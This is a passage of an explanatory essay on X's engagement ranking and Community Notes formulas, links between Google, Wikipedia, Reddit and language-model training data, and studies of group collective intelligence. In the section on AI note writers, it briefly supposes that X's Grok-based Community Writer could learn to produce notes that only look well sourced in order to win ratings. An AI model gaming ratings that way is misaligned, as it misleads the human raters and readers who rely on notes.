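The young Nepalis who backed Karki on Discord knew that they were voting, whereas people who like or reply to a post on X (called Twitter until July 2023) are mostly just reacting. X combines their reactions under two very different rules to decide what other people see. The main feed favours posts that people are likely to act on, even out of anger. Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to misleading posts, favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful.

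### Ranking posts by predicted engagement

X gathers a few thousand candidate posts each time somebody opens the feed. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely this person is to like each post, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. The basic score of a post is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight that X's engineers have given that action. Researchers call this engagement ranking.

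The weights have changed over time. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by the New York University research centre CSMaP, the code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, and a like half the weight of a retweet. A reply therefore had 54 times the weight of a like. X left the weights out of its next release, in January 2026, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm*, but a later update included them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer read the code with the help of AI, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report, so a reply now has only ten times the weight of a like.

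Suppose the model has to rank two posts for the same reader. Post A insults the other political party, and post B explains a new tax rule. The probabilities here are invented, but the weights are those in the blog post:

| Action | Weight | Post A (insult) | Post B (explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 10% |
| Reply | 5 | 4% | 1% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% | 0% |
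| Score | | 0.203 | 0.160 |

Post A ranks first because people want to argue with it. If surveyed, most readers might well say they would rather see more posts like B, but the sum includes only the actions people are likely to take.

Small changes in the weights or predictions can change the ranking. If the predicted chance of a report on A rises from 0.02 to 0.04 percent, A's score falls to 0.156 and B ranks first. The formula multiplies each weight by a predicted probability, not by a count of past reactions, so some users were wrong to believe that the large negative weight meant one report cancels 468 likes. X then adjusts the scores. For example, it multiplies the score of a post from an account the reader doesn't follow by 0.75.

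### What readers say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured posts like A. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

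The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling slightly worse about those opponents. Readers liked the algorithm's choices a little better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the recent political ones (by 0.18), so at least for politics, predicting engagement was a poor way to find out what people wanted to read.

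Asking people directly also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what each user said they wanted, the timeline became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the opponents stayed about the same. The study had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so a platform with more choice might find polite posts by opponents that people would welcome.

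### Switching the algorithm on and off

Annoyance right after reading a tweet is different from a change of mind. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. This result seemed to suggest that feed algorithms matter little in politics.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a reason to doubt this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

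Switching the algorithmic feed on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. For instance, 25 percent of people who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions, although that part of the experiment was three times as large. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than toward the other (affective polarization).

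Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because people follow new accounts. The algorithm showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. This explanation is plausible, and it would also account for the earlier null result on Facebook and Instagram. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and they may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. A more direct test would turn the algorithm on and later off for the same people.

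The size of the effect on engagement may also vary over time. In a simulation based on past retweets, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed would have increased engagement in about a third of the months.

### Changing what the algorithm rewards

Platforms could also keep an algorithm but change its goal. Researchers can now test this without a platform's permission by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear.

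*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users in the run-up to the 2024 US election. A browser extension used a large language model to identify political posts that expressed several kinds of hostility, such as support for undemocratic practices or contempt for the other party. After a three-day baseline, the extension moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, each with its own control group. A week later, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence intervals only just excluded zero. Time spent on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly, though a larger study might have detected small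 changes.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger experiment, which compared five alternative algorithms with the platforms' own rankings on X, Facebook and Reddit. It involved 9,386 people over six months around the same election. Some of the algorithms promoted "bridging" posts, which people on both sides might value, and one added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the five reduced an index of affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

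The effect is small, though the gap had been growing by only about 0.6 degrees a year. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent on X rose by about 19 seconds a day, but fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit. The researchers conclude that bridging content needn't conflict with a business that depends on engagement, which fits their results for X better than those for Facebook and Reddit.

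Both experiments changed only what individual volunteers saw on a computer. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, people would have a reason to write different posts, so the long-term effect could be larger, but nobody has tested this.

### Notes that both sides accept

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software codes as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple average would favor notes supported by the larger political side, so the software estimates how much of each note's support comes from raters' politics.

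*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the model. The predicted rating of note n by rater u is

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The general mean μ is high if people tend to rate notes as helpful, and the rater term i_u is high if the rater is generous. The viewpoints f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale from negative to positive, so their product is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term i_n captures the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. The software shows a note publicly if i_n is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings and stay hidden from the public.

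Raters don't have to state their politics. The software chooses all the terms together so that they predict the actual ratings as closely as possible. If two groups of people keep rating the same notes in opposite ways, the best fit puts the groups at opposite ends of the scale. The software also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for the rater and note terms (0.15) as for the viewpoints (0.03). The fit therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible, and credits a note only for agreement that viewpoint doesn't explain.

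Suppose the same 12 people rate two notes. Nine have a viewpoint of +1 and three have −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.2, let every rater term be 0, and ignore the penalty.

| | Nine raters at +1 | Three raters at −1 | Total helpful | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 9 helpful | 0 helpful | 9 of 12 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 7 helpful | 2 helpful | 9 of 12 | 0.52 |

For note A, the model has to predict a rating of 1 on one side and 0 on the other:

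0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1
0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the equations gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. Note A stays hidden because, in the model, politics accounts for most of its support. For note B, the average ratings are 7/9 and 2/3, so i_n is 0.52 and f_n is only about 0.06, and the note appears. The penalty would lower B's score only slightly, to 0.51. A majority vote would have treated the two notes identically. Adding 90 more supporters at +1 would leave note A at 0.30, because i_n depends on the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, regardless of how many people are on each side.

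This makes it hard for one side to publish a note by recruiting supporters, provided that the software correctly identifies which side they are on. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the penalty pulls a new rater's viewpoint toward zero, so the model treats newcomers as neutral until they have rated enough notes. The model could therefore treat a group of new accounts with the same politics as impartial raters, whose ratings count the most.

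The rule also measures agreement rather than accuracy. If both sides share a mistake, a note that repeats it can pass, so correlated errors are as much of a problem here as in averaging. An accurate note that one side dislikes can stay hidden indefinitely.

### Accurate notes, but few of them

The notes that researchers have checked were mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Allen and others, which found that 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. It also cites Slaughter and others, who found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, and Chuai and others, who found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the writer would delete the post. Miller and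 colleagues work on Community Notes, so they have an interest in favourable evidence, but other people did these studies. The accuracy figure covers one subject on which there is plenty of published evidence, and notes about breaking news may well be less reliable.

A note can't affect people who have already read and reposted the misleading post. Somebody has to notice the post and write a note, and in practice the note needs at least ten ratings before it can appear. X keeps lists of posts for which users have requested notes, and some lists require more requests than others. In June 2026, the median post was ten hours old when it reached the most selective list and three hours old when it reached the broadest.

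Most notes never appear. Among notes by human writers that had received at least ten ratings or a verdict, Miller and colleagues report that 10.4 percent were rated helpful and 9.0 percent unhelpful. The other 80 percent or so were undecided, and these figures leave out many notes that hardly anybody rated. Some hidden notes are surely wrong or unnecessary, so the low rate doesn't show how many useful corrections X withholds. But because Community Notes requires agreement, it usually reaches no decision, whereas the engagement formula can score any post immediately.

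### AI writers and human raters

Writing a careful note takes time, which limits how many posts volunteers can cover. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside people, but that only people rate the notes. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Outside developers can also build one, but it must first pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes, for instance that the links work and that few notes are abusive. How many notes an AI writer may submit each day then depends on how people rate its earlier ones.

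Li and Bakker tested an AI writer of Community Notes in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). People rated 13 percent of its notes as helpful enough to appear and 1 percent as unhelpful, compared with 18 percent and 4 percent of human notes. The comparison is probably unfair to the AI writer, because it submitted its notes later and they collected fewer ratings. It still had a higher success rate than 85 percent of individual human writers, which is possible if a minority of skilled people write a large share of the successful human notes.

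The most productive AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which uses the company's Grok models. Miller and colleagues measured it over four weeks in June 2026. It wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that appeared. Its notes received only 22 percent of people's ratings, because it discards most of its work before anyone sees it. From about 683,000 posts on the broadest list, it drafted notes for 77,000 and submitted notes on 9,000, and 946 posts ended up with a note that people rated helpful. It also withdraws notes when early ratings suggest that they will fail.

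AI and human writers seem to cover partly different posts. Of the posts with a published note, 42 percent had notes proposed only by AI writers and 30 percent only by people. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of published notes rose 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived, although comparing two dates can't show how much of the increase AI writers caused. Miller and colleagues also suggest that people who see a good AI note decide not to write their own. If so, some AI notes replaced notes that people would otherwise have written.

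In a newer format called Collaborative Notes, people also influence the text. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how a language model drafts a note, and people rate it and suggest changes. The model revises the note until it has a stable rating of "helpful" or two weeks have passed.

People still make the final decision under all of these arrangements, but the Community Writer learns from past ratings which notes people approve of. That should make its notes clearer and better sourced, because raters value those qualities. It could also produce notes that merely look well sourced, much as website owners learned to inflate their PageRank scores. X has added a program that compares a note's claims about pictures and videos with screenshots of the note's sources, which should catch some of these notes. Catching the rest depends on volunteers opening the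 links before they rate.

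## How the three systems feed one another, and how they fed language models

Google, Wikipedia and social networks depend on one another. Wikipedia gives Google good pages to list, Google brings Wikipedia many of its readers, and people on social networks share links that draw attention to pages elsewhere. This activity has left an enormous written record, which companies have used to train large language models, including the kind that now drafts Community Notes.

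### What Google and Wikipedia gain from each other

Wikipedia is useful to a search engine partly because few other sites cover as many subjects. *google2wiki*, a public dataset on how often Google's users click through to Wikipedia, has high rates for geography. It suggests that no other popular site has authoritative information about towns and countries, whereas someone looking up a bank may prefer the bank's own website.

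McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, measured what each site would lose without the other. They asked 22 people, most of them students of science, engineering or medicine, to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and secretly removed Wikipedia from some of Google's results. For each search session, the extension randomly left the results alone, hid the boxes of facts that Google had taken from Wikipedia, or hid both those boxes and the links to Wikipedia. Over two to three weeks it recorded 4,092 queries, and Google returned something from Wikipedia for at least 28 percent of them.

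Participants clicked on something 26.1 percent of the time when they could see Wikipedia links among the results, and 14.0 percent of the time when the extension removed those links. The difference is statistically clear if every query is counted separately, but only marginal (p = 0.065) after allowing for the same 22 people having made all the queries.

McMahon and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which a deliberately worse ranking lowered clicks by only 1 percent, and suggest that Wikipedia's effect may be about 80 times as large. The comparison overstates Wikipedia's importance, because their figure covers only queries for which Google would have shown a Wikipedia link, and those are presumably the queries where Wikipedia is most useful. Nayak's estimate that losing Wikipedia would lower Google's quality score by about half a point gives a better sense of scale. That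 is still a lot for one website, about an eighth of the lead over Bing that Google's expert measured.

Wikipedia seems to depend on Google even more. Of the 298 visits to Wikipedia that the extension recorded, 84.5 percent began with a Google search, counting any further pages that people read within half an hour. The sample was small and young, and five of the 22 participants had no recorded visits to Wikipedia, but 18 of the 22 said they always reached it through a search engine. People have to visit Wikipedia before they can edit it, and banners asking readers for donations brought in almost 60 percent of its revenue at the time, so a change to Google's results page could affect Wikipedia's supply of volunteers and money.

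Google had already made such a change by placing panels of facts and direct answers alongside its links. Sixty percent of the panels the participants saw contained material taken directly from Wikipedia. To find out whether the panels kept people from visiting Wikipedia, the researchers gave 224 online workers seven questions each to answer with Google. Some workers, chosen at random, saw results without the Wikipedia-based panels.

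| | Panels shown | Panels hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that led to a Wikipedia visit | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Answers that people said they found on Google | 52% | 9% |
| Answers that people said they found on Wikipedia | 22% | 34% |

Because people were randomly assigned to see the panels or not, this is good evidence that the panels caused the difference, at least for short factual questions. The panels cut visits to Wikipedia by nearly half and led people to credit Google for facts that often came from Wikipedia's volunteers.

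The panels also show that clicks are an imperfect measure of a search engine's quality. Several participants in the first study said they liked not having to open Wikipedia, so a panel can please people while reducing clicks. But when links disappear and nothing replaces them, fewer clicks probably mean worse results.

Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, called this problem the "paradox of reuse". The more useful Wikipedia's content is to other services, the less reason people have to visit Wikipedia. Some people feared a death spiral, in which fewer visitors would mean fewer editors, then worse articles, and eventually worse answers on Google.

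Social networks have a similarly one-sided relationship with Wikipedia. Vincent, Johnson and Hecht (2018) studied Reddit and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They found that Wikipedia brought both sites more visits and engagement, but found little evidence that either site contributed to Wikipedia in return.

### Wikipedia's effect on scientific papers

Wikipedia's editors summarise published research, and researchers read the summaries. Only about 0.01 percent of scientific articles cite Wikipedia, but citations are a poor guide to its influence, because universities discourage them and few experts want to admit that they consulted an encyclopedia. *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) looked for that influence in the words that scientists use.

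They paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. In January 2015 they posted a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. They then compared the articles with chemistry papers published before and after that date, using a score for how much the distinctive words in two documents overlap.

The study needed a control group because a breakthrough in chemistry can prompt both a Wikipedia article and a run of papers on the same subject, even if no chemist reads the article. Choosing at random which articles to post removes this problem. According to a later version of the study, papers became 0.026 percentage points less similar to the articles that Thompson and Hanley had held back, as chemists moved on to other things, and slightly more similar to the posted articles. The two changes differed by 0.033 points. Average similarity was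 only about 1.5 percent to begin with, so this is a relative change of about 2 percent.

The effect of the Wikipedia articles was concentrated among the 4 percent of papers most similar to them, where the number of papers rose by about 7 percent. That comes to 41 papers from Elsevier, which publishes about 16 percent of journal articles, so Thompson and Hanley estimate that each new Wikipedia article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. An earlier version of the study, with a different similarity scale, put the effect at about one meaningful word in 830. Both figures are rough, and the method can't identify which particular papers would have been different without the Wikipedia articles.

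The influence was strongest in the introductions of papers and weakest in the methods sections. Perhaps chemists use Wikipedia to describe their field but not to design experiments. Timing could also explain the difference, because the study covered only papers that appeared three to nine months after the articles, and the chemists had probably chosen their methods much earlier.

The evidence that Wikipedia also brings more citations to the papers it references is weaker. Papers cited in the posted articles received 91 percent more citations than papers cited in the articles held back under one statistical method, but the difference was not significant under another. In the earlier version, Thompson and Hanley also adjusted for how often scientists had cited each paper beforehand, and most of the apparent benefit of extra page views disappeared. The posted articles may have referred to papers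 that were already popular. A second experiment, with 45 articles on econometrics, had too few readers to settle the matter, since the chemistry articles had over thirty times as many.

Still, the main result is one of the few randomised tests of whether one of these systems changes what experts write. It also means the systems are less independent than they look. Suppose a Wikipedia article on purring contains a mistake. If a scientist repeats it in the introduction to a paper, and an editor later cites that paper in the article, the claim gains a respectable source without anyone having checked it.

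The same thing happens to a reader who looks for a second opinion. A person who checks a Google panel, a Wikipedia article and a chatbot may in effect have consulted one source. If three independent sources each have a typical error of 10, their average has a typical error of 5.8. If they draw on much the same material and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error of the average is 9.7, by the correlation formula for averages.

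### Votes that chose what a model read

To predict text, a language model treats the probability of a passage as a product,

p(w₁, w₂, w₃, …) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

where each factor is the chance of the next word, or piece of a word, given everything before it. Training adjusts the model so that text people actually wrote becomes more probable. To predict the end of "the capital of Mongolia is", it helps to have picked up some geography, so a model trained this way on enough text acquires a good deal of what the writers knew.

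The choice of text therefore matters. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes how OpenAI chose it for GPT-2, an influential model from 2019. Huge copies of the web were already available, but much of their content was unintelligible, and paying people to sort through it would have been extremely expensive, so the researchers relied on Reddit's users instead. They collected every outside page linked in a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, roughly the votes for a post minus the votes against it.

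This produced 45 million links. After removing duplicates and cleaning up the text, the researchers had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, which they called WebText. The model learned from the linked pages rather than the discussions about them. WebText also left out Wikipedia, because many of the tests the researchers wanted to use were based on Wikipedia articles.

The aggregation rule selects pages, as PageRank does, but much more crudely. A Reddit post starts with one point from its own writer, so two more votes could be enough to put a linked page into the training data. Radford and colleagues took the votes as a sign that people had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Like the links that Google first counted, the votes were made for other purposes, and none of the voters can have meant to recommend a page for training a language model.

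GPT-2 did better than earlier models on seven of eight standard tests of predicting text, without any training on those tests. It also answered questions about a passage roughly as well as some systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. But Radford and colleagues didn't report how a model of the same size would have done with unfiltered pages, so it's hard to know how much the votes contributed to these results.

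Reddit users' votes also influenced the selection of pages they had not voted on. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained a program to recognise pages that resembled WebText and other trusted collections, and used it to filter a far larger copy of the web. OpenAI also gave Wikipedia extra weight in GPT-3's training data. Wikipedia made up less than 1 percent of the available text but 3 percent of the text used in training, so the model processed it more often than most other material.

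Companies have since become more secretive about their training data, and most of the recent evidence is indirect. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* calls Wikipedia a prime source for models such as GPT and Claude. According to Pew Research Center, bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. That is nearly half the yearly average for people over the past decade, which is about 185 billion views, or 508 million a day. The bot total includes more than training, because some bots work for search engines or look up facts to answer a user's question. Reddit sells access to its text, and both Google and OpenAI signed agreements for it in 2024.

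### Reusing knowledge and adding to it

This history is good evidence that the network is a supplier. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) go further in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that a large model is a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, as writing, printing and libraries are, and that it is a mistake to think of such models mainly as intelligent agents. They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which reduce an unmanageable amount of detail to something people can act on, such as a price or an official category.

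GPT-2's small ability to translate French fits this view. Nobody trained the model specifically to translate, and WebText was mostly in English. But Radford and colleagues found scattered translations in its pages, such as an article that quoted a politician in French and then explained the remark in English. Journalists and other writers had translated these phrases for their readers, and the model learned from their translations. People who later asked GPT-2 to translate a sentence were using the work of writers they didn't know.

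The strongest reply is that models, unlike libraries, now produce results that were in none of their sources. An early example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023. A language model wrote short programs for a puzzle about placing as many points as possible on a grid without three of them in a line. A separate program scored each attempt, and the model then tried to improve the best ones. In the eight-dimensional version, FunSearch found an arrangement of 512 points, while the best that mathematicians had previously found was 496. Models have produced more impressive results since.

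The reply refutes the view that models only retrieve what people have written, but Farrell and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that view. No trader knows a market price beforehand, yet the price is a product of what the traders know. Similarly, FunSearch's language model learned to program from programs that people wrote, so the arrangement of 512 points is partly a product of their work.

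But the comparison with markets leaves out the second program, which checked whether an arrangement was valid and measured its size. That let the system discard bad ideas and build on good ones without human judgment. Where such automatic checks exist, a model can keep improving beyond the human record, and describing it as a way of reusing that record becomes less and less informative. Mathematics and programming have many such checks, but it is much harder to check without people whether a history of Nepal's protests is fair or whether an encyclopedia article gives the right weight to each side. The social-technology view therefore seems right about how models began, but less useful for judging how far they can go.

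### Fewer visits and fewer questions

Even a model that can go beyond its sources needs new ones to keep up with events. The old fear of a death spiral has returned because AI summaries can answer many more kinds of questions than a panel of facts can. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia were down about 8 percent from the same months a year earlier, and it blamed AI search and social media.

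Bots that imitated human visitors had hidden the fall. Computing reports that an apparent surge of readers from Brazil in May turned out to be bots. When the foundation improved its detection and recounted, it found that the seemingly steady readership had shrunk. But the chart that Computing reproduces has revised figures only from April 2025 onwards. If similar bots escaped notice in 2024, the earlier figures are too high and the real fall is smaller than 8 percent. The trend also doesn't show how much of the fall is due to AI and how much to people looking things up in videos instead.

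Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. This comparison resembles the experiment with the panels, except that Google decided which searches got a summary. It tends to show summaries for questions that a short text can answer, and people might have clicked less after those searches anyway.

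Google introduced the summaries in some places before others, and *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses this to isolate their effect. It compares the monthly search traffic of each English Wikipedia article with that of the German or French article on the same subject. Suppose that visits to the English article on purring fell by 10 percent and visits to the German one fell by 3 percent. The 7-point difference would be an estimate of the summaries' effect if both articles would otherwise have followed the same trend.

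AI summaries could have either reduced Wikipedia's traffic or increased it, since they often cite Wikipedia and might send it readers. The method probably understates any effect, because many readers of the English Wikipedia live outside the United States, the traffic data includes visits from other search engines, and Google shows summaries for only some queries.

Fewer visits to Wikipedia don't necessarily mean fewer contributions. Someone who only wants the date of a battle, and gets it from Google, probably wouldn't have edited the article. The English Wikipedia also began losing active editors years before Google's knowledge panels or chatbots appeared, so a further decline wouldn't by itself be evidence that AI was the cause. People were warning of a death spiral around 2015, and Wikipedia has survived the decade since.

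On Stack Overflow, visits and contributions are harder to separate, because asking a question adds to the site. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with activity on Russian and Chinese sites for programmers, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then much less helpful. Within six months of the release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to these sites.

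This comparison is much better evidence of cause than the fall in Wikipedia's readership, although something else could have affected Stack Overflow in the same months. The posts that remained received about the same ratings as before, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have replaced only the trivial questions. The number of new questions has since dropped to a small fraction of its peak. AI isn't to blame for the whole drop, because questions were already declining before ChatGPT and many newcomers had complained of an unfriendly reception.

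A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot is probably better off, since it comes immediately and nobody closes the question as a duplicate. But the exchange is private, so the next person with the same problem can't find it through Google, and other programmers can't vote on the answer or correct it. The company that runs the chatbot may keep the conversation and learn from it, so the loss falls mainly on everyone else, including smaller developers who relied on the public record to train their own models.

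## Measuring how intelligent and how integrated a group is

Most evidence on how well Google, Wikipedia and social networks perform covers one task at a time. For example, *Nature*'s reviewers counted errors in encyclopedia articles, and Google's raters judge search results. But an intelligent person is usually good at many things, so a claim that a group is intelligent needs a broader test. Malone and his collaborators have worked on two measures that might help. The collective intelligence factor, c, is a statistical summary of how well a small group does across different tasks. Integrated information, or phi, measures how much information the state of a whole system provides beyond what its parts provide separately.

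### How to give a group an intelligence test

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. They summarise this tendency with a single general factor, which typically explains 30 to 50 percent of the differences in people's test scores. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied the same method to groups.

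In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. Each group brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed a text. The groups' scores on these tasks had the following correlations:

| | Brainstorming | Puzzles | Moral judgment | Shopping plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 0.30 | | | |
| Moral judgment | 0.12 | 0.27 | | |
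| Shopping plan | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | |
| Typing | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

All ten correlations were positive, with an average of 0.28, so a group that was good at one task tended to be a little better than average at the others. Factor analysis then gives the weighted sum of the five scores, called c, that captures as much of the variation between groups as possible. Here c captured 43 percent of the variation, while the next factor captured 18 percent.

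The 43 percent sounds more impressive than it is. If k tasks all have the same correlation r with each other, the first factor's share of the variation is

[1 + (k − 1)r]/k

If every pair among five tasks had a correlation of 0.28, the first factor would explain 42 percent of the variance, very close to the real result. But with no correlation between the tasks, it would still explain 20 percent, and chance correlations in a small sample push that higher. Woolley and colleagues' check for chance results put the threshold at about 28 percent. The actual first factor was clearly above that, though by less than a comparison with zero suggests.

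Better evidence comes from a task that was not used to calculate c. At the end of the session, each group played checkers against a computer. The groups' scores correlated at 0.52 with c, but only at 0.18 with their members' average intelligence. A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, found a first factor of almost the same size (44 percent). In the two studies combined, c correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with that of the highest-scoring member.

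Other characteristics of the group predicted c better. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also did better, apparently because women scored higher on the eyes test.

### Whether c is established

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest support for c. It pools data from 22 studies, covering 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and the first factor explained 44 percent of the variation, nearly the same as in 2010. How the members worked together predicted c best, followed by their individual skill.

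However, all 22 studies came from the same research team and used its own tests. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that the analysis left out the published studies by other researchers, most of which disagree with it. An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), found 19 separate samples, only seven of them independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Her team's attempts to reproduce c all succeeded, while the independent attempts all failed at least partly.

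One of the failures shows why the percentages should be interpreted carefully. Barlow's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* summarises a study of groups that communicated online. The 2021 review reports that the study's first factor explained 42 percent of the variance, about the same as Woolley's, but the study used only three tasks. With three tasks, the first factor would explain at least 33 percent even if the tasks were unrelated.

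Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-analysed six published samples and concluded that the general factor, c, explains little of the variation in scores on many tasks. In Woolley's first study, c had a correlation of 0.86 with the puzzles, but only 0.42 with moral judgment and 0.38 with brainstorming. Squaring these correlations gives 74, 18 and 14 percent of the variation, and even the low figures overstate how much c explains, because each task's score counts towards c.

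Crede and Howardson also suspected that some groups hardly tried. A group that hardly tries does badly at every task, which makes unrelated tasks look related. Differences between clusters of groups in the data could have the same effect. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to this critique in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

Others accept that groups differ in general ability but attribute this mainly to the intelligence of their members. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) reports three studies with 312 people, in which members' individual IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences in group IQ. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2 percent, so the two results are hard to reconcile if they measure the same thing.

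The studies may have measured different things. In their 2024 study, Rowe and colleagues gave individuals a reasoning test that included matrix puzzles, and gave groups puzzles of the same kind. The correlation between members' average score and the group's score on the puzzles was 0.69, whereas Woolley and colleagues had found 0.19. Members' intelligence seems to matter a great deal when the individual and group tests are alike.

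That study had only 29 groups, and it found that two factors fitted the results better than one. But neither model fitted well by the usual standards, and 29 groups are too few to choose between them. The average correlation between its tasks was 0.26, close to Woolley's 0.28, so the two teams mainly disagree about how to describe similar results. The 29 groups' overall scores did not predict how well they did on a later exercise about surviving on the moon (a correlation of 0.11).

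The newest test is *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025), which gave 105 pairs of students tasks with one right answer. Three of the tasks shared a factor, but it accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in scores on a geography quiz, so the researchers dropped the quiz. The low figure may be entirely due to the quiz being unreliable. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a review by Graf-Drasch and others, who found a single factor only for tasks with a clear solution. They needed several factors to describe performance on tasks such as planning and negotiation, for which people arguably need groups most.

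So there is decent evidence that small groups that do well on one task tend to do somewhat better on others. It isn't established that this is due to a single ability largely separate from their members' intelligence, because other laboratories haven't reproduced that result. Even for predicting performance on new tasks, c has no clear advantage over members' average intelligence. Its average correlation with new tasks was 0.26 in the 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues, while three earlier reviews of group research put the figure for average intelligence at 0.28. In the few studies of c that reported both, individual intelligence was a much worse predictor, at 0.06, but those studies covered only five samples.

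This work is weak evidence about the web, because the groups had two to six members, who usually spent an hour or two together. The factor c also describes differences between many comparable groups, and there is only one web. So even if every laboratory reproduced c, nobody could calculate it for Google, Wikipedia and social networks taken together.

### What phi measures

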